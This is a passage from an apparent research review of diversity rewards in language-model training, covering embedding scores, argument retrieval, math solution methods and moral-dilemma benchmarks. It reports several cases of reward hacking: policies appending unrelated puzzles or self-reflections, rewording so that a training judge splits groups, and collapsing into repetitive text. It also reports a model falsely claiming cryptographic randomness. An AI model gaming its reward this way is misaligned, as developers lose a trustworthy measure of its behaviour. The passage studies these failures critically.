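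The version of the reward that Chen and colleagues use in training, $\log\det(L + I)$, has the same problem. Two identical answers score $\log 3$. The reworded SONAR pair scores 0.026 above that and the negated pair 0.013 above it, again a ratio of two to one. A bolder change of style could raise the score much more. If a new voice and format reduced the similarity of two agreeing answers to 0.8, the determinant of $L$ would be 0.36, about nine times that of the negated pair.

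Older models had this weakness too. *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (Blagec, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tested six of them on sentences from medical research. All six scored 13 pairs that differed by a negation as more similar, on average, than 11 pairs that experts had rated as highly similar, though these samples are very small.

Embedding models do register the word "not". *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports that, in a model that matches images with text, adding "not" moved a text's embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction for different concepts. But cosine similarity adds up agreement over the whole embedding, so agreement in other directions can easily outweigh a change in one. Cao improved the detection of negation, without retraining any model, by giving more weight to the dimensions that respond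 to it.

How much a negation affects an embedding score depends on what else changes. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) studies models that match text with audio recordings. In one model, switching between affirming and denying a sound changed the embedding only 12% as much as naming a different sound did. A blogger's answer can likewise change in many ways besides its verdict, such as in its examples or in who is supposedly speaking.

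Still, sentences that differ by one word are the hardest for an embedding to tell apart. Someone who tells the blogger to publish a positive review will usually give different reasons from someone who advises honesty, and an embedding can detect the difference in vocabulary. Sparacino and colleagues found that pairs of ordinary arguments from opposite sides of a claim shared only 9% of their combined vocabulary. Evidence from full arguments is therefore a better guide to how embeddings handle moral answers than evidence from negated sentences.

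### Finding arguments on the right side

The study by Sparacino and colleagues provides such evidence. They gave embedding models queries that paired a claim with an instruction, such as to find statements rejecting the claim. The models had to pick out the arguments that took the requested side from a collection covering many claims. For a query with $R$ correct arguments, the researchers counted how many of the $R$ arguments most similar to the query were correct. They also counted the errors in which an argument took the wrong side of the right claim and those in which it was about another claim.

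On 71 claims that the researchers had set aside for testing, fewer than 1% of the arguments that the strongest model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, returned were about another claim, but 39.7% took the wrong side. The instruction helped only a little. The collection contained about as many arguments for the claims as against them, so a search that ignored the requested side would have been wrong about half the time.

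To see which words mattered, the researchers removed the words of the query one at a time and measured how much the similarity changed. Words in the claim accounted for 75% of the total change. This may be partly because the claims were longer than the instructions, which had only a few words. Removing the stance words is a more direct test. Without a word like "rejecting", the query no longer excludes arguments on the wrong side, so their similarity to it should rise noticeably. It rose by only 0.036 on average. Removing a word can also make a query ungrammatical, which may affect the similarity for reasons unrelated to stance.

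Processing two texts together instead of embedding them separately evidently does not help much if the model has not been trained to attend to stance. When Sparacino and colleagues added a reranker, a model that processes the query and an argument together before scoring them, the share of arguments on the wrong side fell only from 39.7% to 38.5%.

The researchers cut the wrong-side share to 2% by fine-tuning the embedding model on stance, using about 32,000 triplets. Each triplet had a query, an argument on the requested side and an argument about the same claim on the other side. When they then added the untuned reranker, the share went back up to 35.3%.

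The tuned model became less sensitive to topic, however. On a second set of claims, with arguments written by GPT-5, the share of arguments that took the requested side but concerned a different claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. Sparacino and colleagues call this topical collapse and attribute it to training examples in which right and wrong answers differed only in stance. They partly corrected it by adding off-topic examples and arguments that a language model had rewritten to reverse their stance. On a larger test set of 750 claims, this reduced the off-topic share from 11.7% to 7.8% but raised the wrong-side share from 3.9% to 6.2%. With a smaller model, Instructor-XL, adding off-topic examples halved the off-topic share but raised the wrong-side share from 17.5% to 28.2%.

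A similarity model that gives too little weight to topic might still be acceptable in a diversity reward, since all the answers in a group respond to the same question. Giving too much weight to stance words would be more dangerous. Sparacino and colleagues found that the tuned models relied heavily on words such as "supports" and "refutes". If a reward used a similarity model like this, a policy could perhaps raise its score by adding such words to answers that all give the same advice.

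All of these results concern searching under an instruction, whereas an embedding-based diversity reward measures the distance between answers, with no instruction that names a side. An embedding model could fail to account for the word "rejecting" in a query and still place the supporters and opponents of a claim in separate regions. So although the 39.7% shows that a strong, recent embedding model doesn't reliably use stance even when the query specifies one, it doesn't estimate how often an embedding reward would confuse two stances.

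*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) reports a case closer to that of a diversity reward. It describes a model that considers questions without a single right answer from several roles in turn. The developers embedded each role's opinion and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. They abandoned this score because it was sensitive to word choice and did not fully capture how the opinions differed in meaning, though they give no error rate for it. The combined score they adopted instead also measures the form of the opinions, since it draws on vocabulary, sentence length, sentence patterns and similar features.

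### The same mistake with solution methods

The most careful comparison of diversity scores with human judgment comes from mathematics, where Lee and colleagues asked whether the scores detect different ways of solving a problem. They define approach-level diversity as variation in the strategies that correct solutions to the same problem use. Two solutions follow different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of three respects:

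- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry;
- the way the solution sets up the problem, for example through an auxiliary function or by direct substitution;
- the viewpoint, such as coordinate geometry or classical geometry without coordinates.

Differences in notation, layout or length of explanation do not count. A similar definition for moral answers would have to specify which differences in advice count as a different stance.

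Even in mathematics, people do not always agree on what counts as a real difference between solutions. The researchers collected 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 problems, and two people judged whether the solutions in each pair used the same approach. The 17 judges all had degrees in engineering-related fields. The two judges agreed on 80% of the pairs overall and 91% for algebra, but only 67% for geometry and for counting and probability.

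Lee and colleagues compared these labels with two diversity scores. One was based on shared word pairs, and the other on cosine distance between embeddings from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the model that did best in the argument search. Both scores were sometimes higher for two solutions with the same approach than for two with different approaches. In one example, two solutions both used the discriminant of a quadratic but arranged the algebra differently. They scored as more diverse than a pair that used different methods with similar notation.

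One reason is that correct solutions to a problem tend to share boilerplate, such as restating the same conditions, taking the same first steps and presenting the answer in the same format. For each word in a solution, Lee and colleagues measured what fraction of the correct solutions to that problem contained it. The average was 61.2% on the median problem. When they split the problems at this median, both scores were much worse at telling approaches apart in the half with more overlap.

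Moral answers may have even more boilerplate. Zhang and colleagues saw trained models set out the case for each side before making a recommendation. Two answers to the blogger that describe the offer, the readers' trust and the value of the partnership could be almost identical until the last sentence, where one recommends honesty and the other recommends praise. A similarity score computed over the whole text would then be very high.

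The other reason is paraphrase. The researchers rewrote each solution at two levels while keeping its approach. The lighter rewriting changed only local wording or notation, such as turning $y = mx + b$ into $mx - y + b = 0$. The heavier one also changed the overall presentation, for example from compact to wordy. The lighter rewriting was enough to reverse the order of the distances, and the heavier one added little. A policy could therefore raise such a score without an elaborate persona or format.

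### What embedding scores do detect

Embedding scores still carry some information despite these failures. Lee and colleagues also compared sets of four correct solutions, where one set contained one more approach than the other, and counted how often a score ranked the more varied set higher. To do this at scale, they used an LLM judge to group the solutions by approach, after checking that it agreed with the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs.

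The scores distinguished one approach from two, but did poorly at distinguishing two from three or three from four. This held for solutions from three models and for a harder set of competition problems. It also held when the researchers replaced Qwen3-Embedding-8B with each of four other embedding models, two of them designed for computer code, so the problem was not specific to that model.

On moral questions with only two plausible stances, a developer may only need to know whether a model's answers take one stance or both. If the result from mathematics carried over, an embedding score could roughly detect when the answers all agree. But the solutions in the ranking test came from models that had not been trained to raise the score. In such samples, different approaches tend to use different words and formulas, which can help the score tell them apart. The paraphrase test changes only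 the wording, and a model rewarded for embedding distance can do the same. A score that works on a model's ordinary answers may therefore stop working once it is used as a reward. Lee and colleagues did find that the number of approaches fell in models they trained on such scores.

Embedding scores can also agree with people's general sense of variety. *PLDiv* (2026) compares several of these scores with human diversity ratings for sets of ten responses to the same prompt. The measure it proposes tracked the ratings well for prompt completion and dialogue, but less well for story completion. It also tracked sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. However, nobody asked the raters to count positions on a disputed question, and they may have rated responses as varied because of their subject matter or tone.

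The kind of diversity a score detects depends heavily on the embedding model used to compute it. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) benchmarks 21 diversity measures and recomputes them with different embedding models. The measures could not capture variety of meaning when they used embeddings from a model trained to represent writing style. Rankings of the measures sometimes differed even between models designed to represent meaning. The paper recommends checking that an embedding responds to the intended kind of diversity before relying on it.

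Training data can make an embedding model sensitive to stance if someone knows which side each text is on. Introne inferred Twitter users' views on climate change from the accounts they retweeted, then fine-tuned an embedding model on pairs of their sentences. For two users on the same side, the target was the untuned model's similarity score. For users on opposite sides, Introne tried setting the target to −1 or reversing the sign of any positive score. This works for an issue with two well-known camps, but a new dilemma such as the blogger's has none, so someone would first have to label the answers.

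A developer can check an existing embedding with far fewer labels. People write answers to a set of dilemmas, expressing every stance on each dilemma in the same few styles, so that style and stance vary independently. For each dilemma, the developer then picks one pair of answers that agree but differ in style and one pair that disagree but share a style, and records which pair the embedding places further apart. If the disagreeing pair is further apart in most comparisons, the embedding can distinguish stances even when the style changes. If that pair is further apart in half of them or fewer, a reward built on the embedding will score a new style at least as highly as a new conclusion.

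## What did models do when they were trained on diversity rewards?

An inaccurate diversity score gives a wrong measurement when applied to a fixed set of answers, but when used as a reward it also changes which answers the model gives. Researchers have seen this in mathematics, general chat, stories and open-ended conversation, but none counted moral positions. The closest they came was counting recommended cities, which resemble a stance, and solution methods, which resemble the reasons for one.

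### Rewards for unusual word sequences

Li and colleagues tried replacing the classifier in their method, Darling, with a simple measure of wording. An answer's diversity score was the share of its four-word sequences that appeared in none of the other answers to the same prompt. As in Darling, training multiplied this score by the quality reward, so an answer would get no reward if all its sequences appeared in other answers and the full quality reward if none did.

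They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way on 10,000 prompts from real users, with a reward model scoring the quality of each whole answer. To count distinct answers, they used a classifier trained on human labels of which answers differ in meaning.

| Model | Distinct answers | Distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.28 | 93.9% |
| Quality reward only | 2.28 | 94.1% |
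| Quality times unusual word sequences | 3.59 | 95.6% |
| Darling | 5.49 | 96.0% |

The reward for word sequences left the model with more varied wording than it had at the start, but about a third fewer distinct answers. It still recovered a little under half of the distinct answers lost with the quality reward alone. A reward for unusual words can produce some variety of meaning because answers that say different things also tend to use different words. Chat quality held up too, with GPT-4o preferring this model's answers to a reference model's 54% of the time after a correction for length, compared with 53% for the quality reward alone and 55% for Darling.

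Darling's lead is harder to interpret because its classifier learned from the same human labels as the one that counted distinct answers. The two may make the same errors, so a policy that exploits errors in one could also raise its score on the other. Darling's result also depended on how training computed advantages. All three trained models in the table were trained without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can magnify tiny differences in reward. With that division, Darling produced only 3.35 distinct answers, fewer than the cruder reward achieved without it.

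The number of different recommendations may also be lower than 3.59, since the count can separate answers that differ only in their reasons.

Li and colleagues also used the same reward to train Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 math problems, with a program that checked only the final answer. The model's average single-attempt accuracy on four competition benchmarks was 22.5%, slightly below the 23.4% it reached when trained with the quality reward alone. The researchers read the solutions and found that the model often switched to another language or commented on how hard the problem was.

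In one example, the model gives its final answer, 8, and then adds sections on which parts were hard, what it learned, which similar problems it expects and how it would rate the difficulty. These sections raise the diversity score because other solutions are unlikely to contain the same reflections. They cannot lower the quality reward because the checking program ignores them.

Models can also raise a diversity score by writing longer answers. Hu and colleagues compared rules for which solutions could earn the diversity reward in DIVER, their method for mathematics. When all solutions or only the wrong ones could earn it, solutions became extremely long and test accuracy dropped sharply. A penalty on length stopped the growth, but accuracy stayed poor. Only DIVER's own rule, which restricts the reward to correct solutions, prevented both problems. Because it depends on knowing which solutions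 are correct, this rule cannot be used on moral dilemmas.

### Rewards for distance between embeddings

Chen and colleagues saw a similar exploit with DQO, their reward for answers whose embeddings spread widely. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and at first based the quality reward only on the final answer. The model learned to solve the problem and then add unrelated text. In one example, it correctly works out that a girl has 110 coins, then starts a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5. Because the embedding covers the whole text, adding different material to each answer can move the embeddings apart even if the solutions are identical.

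To make off-topic text earn less, Chen and colleagues multiplied the diversity score by the similarity between the embeddings of the problem and the answer. The policy learned to exploit this reward too. In one example, it correctly works out that a man called Bobby spends 5 hours on lunches and breaks, then invents and solves another problem about walking Bobby's dog. The new problem is close enough to the original to keep the similarity high, but it still adds text that the other answers lack.

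The behaviour disappeared when Chen and colleagues replaced the check on the final answer with a reward model that scores the whole response. Quality rewards for moral answers usually score the whole response too, so ending advice to the fashion blogger with a puzzle about a dog would probably lower the score. An opening anecdote or the voice of a retired editor might not lower it, as long as it was relevant and well written. Such a reward model can discourage padding without rewarding the policy for varying its advice.

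Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini compare the variety of answers from DQO with that of models trained on quality alone. On both general instructions and short stories, it gave DQO 0.8 and the other model 0.4. For the instructions, it cited varied formatting, lists and humorous tones. For the stories, it noted that DQO's were mostly about retired people reflecting on their past, but that the characters' names and professions varied. In a small study with 18 prompts, people also generally found DQO's answers more varied. Most of the differences that GPT-4o-mini listed, however, would not change an answer's stance.

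One experiment measured a kind of conclusion. The model had to recommend a city to visit and give a short reason. Chen and colleagues compared training on quality alone with two embedding rewards, one based on the average distance between answers and the other on DQO's determinant. They sampled 100 answers from each trained model. The last column below shows the entropy of the recommended cities, calculated with the same formula as for stances.

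| Training | Recommended cities | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality reward only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 0.19 |
| Average distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 | 1.60 |
| Determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven other cities 1 each | 2.19 |

Both embedding rewards changed the recommended city, so this kind of reward can vary a model's conclusions. With average distance as the reward, two cities received 85 of the 100 recommendations. Chen and colleagues had predicted this clustering for average distance.

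However, the task suits embeddings unusually well, because a different city changes the answer's topic, and the city's name makes up much of a reply that contains only a name and a short reason. In contrast, answers recommending an honest review and those recommending a positive one are about the same dress, and the verdict may take up one sentence in twenty.

### What happened to solution methods

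Lee and colleagues tested more directly whether diversity rewards increase variety in anything besides wording. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100 steps. They compared plain GRPO, which rewards only correctness, with DQO and two versions of DIVER, one that rewards low word overlap and one that rewards unusual equations. They then had each model generate 64 solutions to each of 150 problems that can be solved by at least three methods.

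Their measure, Cov@16, is the average number of different methods in a random set of 16 correct solutions. GPT-5.2 first sorts the $M$ correct solutions to a problem into groups by method. If group $i$ contains $n_i$ solutions, then

$$\text{Cov@16} = \sum_i \left(1 - \frac{\binom{M-n_i}{16}}{\binom{M}{16}}\right)$$

The fraction is the chance that all 16 solutions come from outside group $i$, so each term is the chance that at least one comes from that group. Suppose that 60 of 64 correct solutions use algebra and 4 use geometry. The 16 solutions are then certain to include algebra and have a 69% chance of including geometry, so Cov@16 is 1.69. An even split would give almost exactly 2. The same formula could count stances if someone sorted the answers by their advice.

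Lee and colleagues also checked their results by retraining the 3B model with three random seeds and by having Claude Sonnet 5 sort the solutions from the original 3B runs. The table shows Cov@16 for each check.

| Training | 3B | 3B, mean of three seeds | 3B, Claude as judge | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.30 | n/a | 2.13 | 1.96 |
| Plain GRPO | 1.79 | 1.71 | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| DQO | 1.85 | 1.69 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
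| DIVER, word overlap | 1.52 | 1.61 | 1.76 | 1.52 |
| DIVER, equations | 1.88 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.57 |

Every trained model used fewer methods than its base model. In the original 3B runs, DQO and the equation version of DIVER slightly beat plain GRPO, by 0.07 and 0.10 methods. But over three seeds, only the equation version had a higher average than GRPO, and the difference was well within the variation between seeds. When Claude sorted the solutions, none of the diversity-trained models beat GRPO. At 7B, all three fell below GRPO by 0.19 to 0.25, although Lee and colleagues repeated only the 3B runs with other seeds.

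Longer training reduced the number of methods further. After 200 steps, the 3B model had 1.45 methods under both GRPO and the word-overlap version of DIVER, and 1.59 under DQO. But accuracy under DQO had not improved since step 100, while accuracy under GRPO had risen from 27.8% to 31.4%, so the model may have kept more methods under DQO partly because it learned less.

DIVER's own scores gave no sign of this loss. Hu and colleagues had shown that its word-overlap and equation scores stayed high during training while they declined under two other methods, and Lee and colleagues likewise found that DIVER maintained them. To see what the word-overlap score was picking up, they examined the period from step 25 to step 100, in which it rose. If $\alpha$ is the share of solution pairs that use the same method, and $\mu_{\text{same}}$ and $\mu_{\text{diff}}$ are the average distances within and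 between methods, the score is

$$T = \alpha\,\mu_{\text{same}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mu_{\text{diff}}$$

and its change over the period is

$$\Delta T = \bar\alpha\,\Delta\mu_{\text{same}} + (1-\bar\alpha)\,\Delta\mu_{\text{diff}} + \Delta\alpha\,(\bar\mu_{\text{same}} - \bar\mu_{\text{diff}})$$

where a bar marks the average of the values at the start and end. The term with $\Delta\mu_{\text{same}}$ is the gain from making solutions with the same method less alike, and it accounted for 80.6% of the rise. A policy that used a wider mix of methods would instead have raised the score through the term with $\Delta\alpha$.

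Part of the 80.6% may reflect how many pairs shared a method. If 80% of pairs do, and all distances grow equally, these pairs account for 80% of the gain. The percentage alone therefore doesn't show that the policy disproportionately varied its wording within a method. The equation version gives stronger evidence, because equations became much more varied in sets of four solutions that shared a method but changed little in sets that mixed two methods.

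Moral answers can start out mostly in agreement. If seven of eight answers advise the blogger to be honest, 21 of the 28 pairs, or 75%, already share a stance. Rewording the majority's advice can then greatly raise a diversity score that averages over pairs.

Hu and colleagues argue that their measures capture more than surface variation. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 rank the solutions from several models, and DIVER's came first in 76.4% of cases. But the criteria were completeness, logical consistency, relevance and efficiency, none of which measures how much solutions to the same problem differ. The ranking is evidence that DIVER's solutions are good, but those solutions could still use fewer methods, as Lee and colleagues found.

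These runs show that a model can earn a diversity reward while its reasoning becomes less varied. They could not test whether a minority stance would survive the same training, because correct solutions to a problem share a conclusion.

### Rewards from a classifier or an LLM judge

Word counts and embeddings do not identify conclusions or methods, so an obvious remedy is to have a language model decide which answers really differ. Darling does this with a trained classifier, and the examples that Li and colleagues print are encouraging. Before training, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the same answer all four times to each of three prompts. It recommended Amazon for a leather wallet, chose 53 as a number from 1 to 100, and chose the quokka as an animal. After training, it recommended Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each, chose 53 twice and 67 and 73 once each, and chose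 the quokka twice and the axolotl and narwhal once each. The entropy of the choices rose from 0 to 1.5 bits for each prompt.

These are a few chosen examples, and each prompt has many equally acceptable answers. The trained model also added explanations that nobody had requested, including for the user who wanted a wallet and had explicitly declined to hear the reasoning. Three of the four number answers included the claim that the number came from a cryptographically strong random number generator, which is almost certainly false. So Darling's reward can change the conclusion, but it can also encourage new justifications for the same one.

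Lee and colleagues ran a stricter test in mathematics, using different judges for the reward and the evaluation. During training, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B grouped the correct solutions to each problem by method, and each solution earned a diversity reward that depended on the number $n$ of solutions in its group. They trained the 3B model with each of three reward formulas, all of which give a reward of 1 to a solution that is alone in its group. They then compared the results with the earlier runs, using GPT-5.2 as the held-out judge.

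| Training | Reward for a solution in a group of seven | Cov@16, training judge | Cov@16, held-out judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | n/a | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Plain GRPO | n/a | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Square root, $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 0.38 | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| Smoothed square root, $\sqrt{3/(n+2)}$ | 0.58 | 1.79 | 1.50 |
| Linear, $1/n$ | 0.14 | 1.71 | 1.49 |

GPT-5.2, the held-out judge, counted fewer methods under all three rewards than under plain GRPO. Qwen, the training judge, counted slightly more under two of the three than under plain GRPO. GPT-5.2 counted more methods than Qwen in the solutions of the base model and plain GRPO, but fewer in those of every model trained on Qwen's judgments.

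Lee and colleagues tracked the square-root run step by step. The number of methods fell by 18% according to the training judge and 38% according to the held-out judge. Within the first few steps, the judge that had initially counted more methods was counting fewer than the other. Under plain GRPO, the number fell by 16% and 22%, respectively. The training judge's counts therefore showed almost none of the extra loss that came with the reward based on its own judgments.

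Under the square-root formula, a judge's mistakes can raise a policy's reward. If eight solutions use the same method and the judge groups them correctly, each receives $1/\sqrt{8}$, or 0.35. If a difference in presentation leads the judge to split them into two groups of four, each receives 0.5. The reward rises by 41% without a new method, so training makes solutions that cause such splits more common.

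Judges do mistake superficial differences for different solutions. When Lee and colleagues were developing the prompt for GPT-5.2, simple instructions often led the judge to separate solutions because of notation, formatting or an added checking step. They then listed these differences in the prompt as ones to ignore and told the judge to merge groups when in doubt. The policy still learned to exploit the Qwen judge, though Lee and colleagues do not identify which features it used.

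The three judge-reward models showed none of the usual signs of trouble. They solved between 29.4% and 29.7% of olympiad problems on a single attempt, compared with 27.8% for plain GRPO. They would have looked better than the GRPO model to a developer who monitored only accuracy and the training judge, and would have seemed to use about as many methods.

The held-out judge, GPT-5.2, can also make mistakes, although it disagreed with people on only two of the 64 pairs of solutions where the human labels agreed. Those solutions came from models that had not been trained against a judge, and GPT-5.2 might be less reliable on solutions from a policy that had learned to score well with a similar judge. The experiment also covers only one small model.

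Identifying what a moral answer recommends might be easier for a judge than comparing two proofs, but the incentive would be the same. If the judge treated "publish an honest review" and "publish a frank but generous review" as different positions, a policy could get more reward by alternating between them without ever recommending praise. Lee and colleagues' result is a reason to expect this behaviour and to look for it with a held-out judge, but it doesn't show how often the behaviour would occur.

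### Stories and open-ended conversation

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examines two features of stories that lie between wording and conclusion: the type of opening and the emotional arc, or how the mood develops. Both became less varied even when training used techniques meant to preserve diversity. According to the paper, researchers usually evaluate such techniques using scores based on words or embeddings, which can overlook these patterns.

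Its preliminary diagnosis is that the policy exploits implicit preferences in the training signal, which training then amplifies. For example, raters might slightly prefer stories that end hopefully. A slight preference for cautious or conventional advice could narrow moral answers in the same way. But the diagnosis concerns emotional arcs in stories, which differ from moral positions, so it does not establish why answers to dilemmas narrow.

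Embeddings can also make texts look more alike than they are. Karouzos and colleagues found that post-training brought the embeddings of Olmo 3's stories close together, but a classifier for logical relations still labeled the stories distinct. Embedding distance is therefore an unreliable measure of whether a model has lost conclusions or gained new ones.

Sometimes the diversity score rises because the text has stopped making sense. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had several copies of a model talk to one another without a set topic, usually three copies for 200 rounds. They used embedding distance to measure how far each conversation moved from its starting point and how much separate conversations differed. They then tried 13 kinds of intervention, including new prompts, higher sampling temperatures and reinforcement learning with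 a diversity reward.

Only the diversity reward, which Kong and colleagues tested on Qwen-7B, significantly increased the differences between conversations. When they read the transcripts, they found that each conversation had degenerated into repetitive and often nonsensical text. The repeated sequences differed from one conversation to the next, which increased the distance between their embeddings. Within a conversation, the reward did not reliably increase semantic diversity.

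A quality reward that covers the whole text would probably prevent such an extreme outcome. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, a count of distinct words also showed the failure that the embedding score did not detect, because the trained model's vocabulary stopped growing early in the conversation. That count would not detect repeated advice in eight fluent answers to the blogger, because the answers could keep using new words to give the same advice.

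## Do diversity-seeking training methods lead to different moral conclusions?

Zhang and colleagues ran the closest test on moral questions, training two models on moral dilemmas with five methods. Four of the methods maximise reward, and the fifth is FlowRL, the distribution-matching method. They expected FlowRL to have an advantage because a dilemma can have several defensible answers. It had no clear advantage, and the answers they printed for the fashion blogger dilemma all gave much the same advice. They concluded that alignment, the effort to make models act on human values, does not inherently need algorithms that preserve diversity. Their results support a narrower claim, because the experiment did not count how many positions each model took.

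### The benchmark and the judge

The dilemmas come from *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 moral scenarios. In some, a person asks for advice, and in others an AI system has to act on its own. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote the rubrics, one for each scenario, and a second expert reviewed each rubric. The rubrics average 23 criteria, each weighted from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). The benchmark is meant to score reasoning rather than verdicts. About 39% of the criteria assess whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations, 37% whether its reasoning is clear and logical, and only 24% whether the outcome is helpful and harmless.

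In MoReBench-Theory, a separate set of 150 examples, the model is told to reason within a named moral theory. Since the prompt fixes the theory, agreement between answers is weak evidence about whether a model can offer competing views. Zhang and colleagues also list the benchmark's five theories as including care ethics and justice as fairness instead of Scanlon's contractualism and Gauthier's contractarianism, so it is unclear exactly what their Theory scores cover.

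Training requires a judge model to score a huge number of answers, and using GPT-5 for this would have cost too much. Zhang and colleagues instead collected answers in varied styles and stances from several models, had GPT-5 mark them against the rubrics, and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to reproduce the marks. On validation data, the smaller model's marks matched GPT-5's 87.07% of the time on MoReBench-Public, the main set, and 69.21% on Theory.

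Because of the disagreement on three in ten Theory judgments, a policy could find answers that only the small judge rates highly. *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that policies trained on an LLM judge's rubric scores inherit that judge's biases. GPT-5 is also an imperfect substitute for the experts. The benchmark's developers compared several judges with human labels on 100 scenarios, and GPT-5 did best, with an F1 score (which counts both missed and false detections) of 77% on its weakest category of answers. Zhang and colleagues do not make clear whether GPT-5 or the small judge produced their final scores. If the small judge did, some of the gains may come from its mistakes.

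### The scores

The four reward-maximising methods were PPO, GRPO, REINFORCE++ and DAPO. PPO trains a second network to predict rewards, while GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. REINFORCE++ normalises advantages globally rather than within each group, and DAPO changes how training limits each update and how it samples data. Each table cell gives the score of a single answer, followed by the average score of eight answers, both out of 1.

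| Method | Public, Qwen2.5-7B | Public, Llama-3.1-8B | Theory, Qwen2.5-7B | Theory, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.44 / 0.45 | 0.45 / 0.43 | 0.49 / 0.51 |
| PPO | 0.51 / 0.52 | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.55 / 0.50 | 0.52 / 0.54 |
| GRPO | 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.53 / 0.54 | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.60 / 0.57 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.64 / 0.64 |
| DAPO | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.72 | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.74 / 0.76 |
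| FlowRL | 0.60 / 0.61 | 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.72 / 0.70 |

DAPO had the highest score in every comparison. FlowRL beat PPO and GRPO throughout, and it beat REINFORCE++ on Theory but not on Public with the Qwen model. On the eight-answer averages, FlowRL trailed DAPO by 0.06 to 0.12, while PPO trailed it by 0.15 to 0.22. The spread among the reward-maximising methods was therefore larger than the gap between DAPO and FlowRL. FlowRL was the only distribution-matching method tested, so its rank may depend as much on implementation details as on its objective. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that few such methods exist.

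They also argue that FlowRL's supposed diversity did not improve its performance over several samples. The average of eight scores cannot test this, because it has the same expected value as a single score. A model that repeats one answer scoring 0.6 eight times averages 0.6, and so does a model that gives eight different answers scoring 0.6 each. Counting the distinct recommendations among the eight answers would have distinguished these two models.

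### Six answers to the blogger

For the blogger's dilemma, Zhang and colleagues printed condensed versions of two answers from each of three trained models. These are the recommendations.

| Method | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| FlowRL | Post an authentic, professional review and give the brand constructive feedback in private |
| FlowRL | Share an honest, constructive assessment and ask the brand's PR manager about a replacement or return |
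| DAPO | Talk to the brand privately first, then post a candid review with suggestions and a proposed remedy |
| DAPO | Give a mixed but truthful evaluation and contact the PR manager to align expectations and find a remedy |
| REINFORCE++ | Keep records, contact the PR manager and publish a constructive but truthful critique |
| REINFORCE++ | Disclose clearly, criticise constructively and ask the PR manager about a return or exchange |

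All six answers analyse the situation, then set out the advantages and drawbacks of a positive review and an honest one, and then decide. They also give nearly the same reasons. Career access counts in favour of praise and readers' trust against it, with some mention of a backlash or legal risk. Zhang and colleagues found that the answers differed mainly in wording.

All six answers recommend an honest review, so their stance entropy is zero. Writing to the brand before publishing could count as a separate stance, but the clearest example of that comes from DAPO, so there is no sign that FlowRL produced more variety.

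Two answers per model are too few to show that a model always gives the same advice. If a model recommended praise 30% of the time, two random answers would both recommend honesty 49% of the time. At the $\beta$ of 15 that Zhu and colleagues use, the simple formula implies that with a reward gap of 0.1, positive reviews would make up about 18% of answers, and two random answers would both be honest 67% of the time. A researcher needs 29 answers to the same dilemma to have a 95% chance of seeing a stance that appears in 10% of answers at least once.

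Zhang and colleagues also do not show any answers from the untrained models. If those models already recommended honesty every time, there was no variety of positions for training to remove. The case study covers only one dilemma, so it does not show how the models respond to questions that divide people more evenly.

### Are good moral answers really more alike?

To explain the scores, Zhang and colleagues compared high-reward answers to moral dilemmas with high-reward solutions to mathematics problems. They embedded 500 per question with a small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and mapped the embeddings in two dimensions using t-SNE, which tries to keep close neighbours together. In the six cases they show, the mathematics solutions form several separate clusters, while the moral answers gather around one region. They infer that good moral answers converge on a few ethically appropriate frameworks.

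The map cannot establish that the answers agree, because embeddings tend to reflect topic more than stance, and these answers all discuss both options at length before giving a verdict. t-SNE also distorts distances, so a cluster's size on the map is a poor guide to how varied its answers are. Finding out how many of the 500 answers recommend praise would require reading them or labeling them with a tested classifier.

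The way each reward selects answers could produce the same pattern. A mathematics checker accepts any method that reaches the right number, but a rubric gives a high score only to answers that mention many of the same 20 or more points. High-scoring moral answers must therefore share much of their content, even if they reach opposite verdicts. The benchmark's developers also note that longer answers tend to score higher because they have more chances to meet criteria. Rewarding both shared points and length could easily lead a policy to the template of the six blogger answers, which give each side's considerations and then a practical compromise.

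It is harder to tell whether the rubrics also favour particular verdicts. For each of 30 cases, the benchmark's developers picked one of the two conclusions at random and asked an expert to write a high-quality argument for it. Other experts wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite conclusions. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, which was not a significant difference, so the developers considered the rubrics unbiased.

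However, random assignment hides the kind of bias that matters here. Suppose every rubric favoured one conclusion by 0.2, but the favoured conclusion varied from case to case. The first set of arguments would be on the favoured side about half the time, so the two averages would be nearly equal. A policy trained on those rubrics would still learn to give the favoured conclusion in each case. A more relevant measure would be the typical gap between the two arguments within a case, compared with the gap between two equally good arguments for the same conclusion. The test also compared only the two opposing choices, so it could not reveal a preference for compromises.

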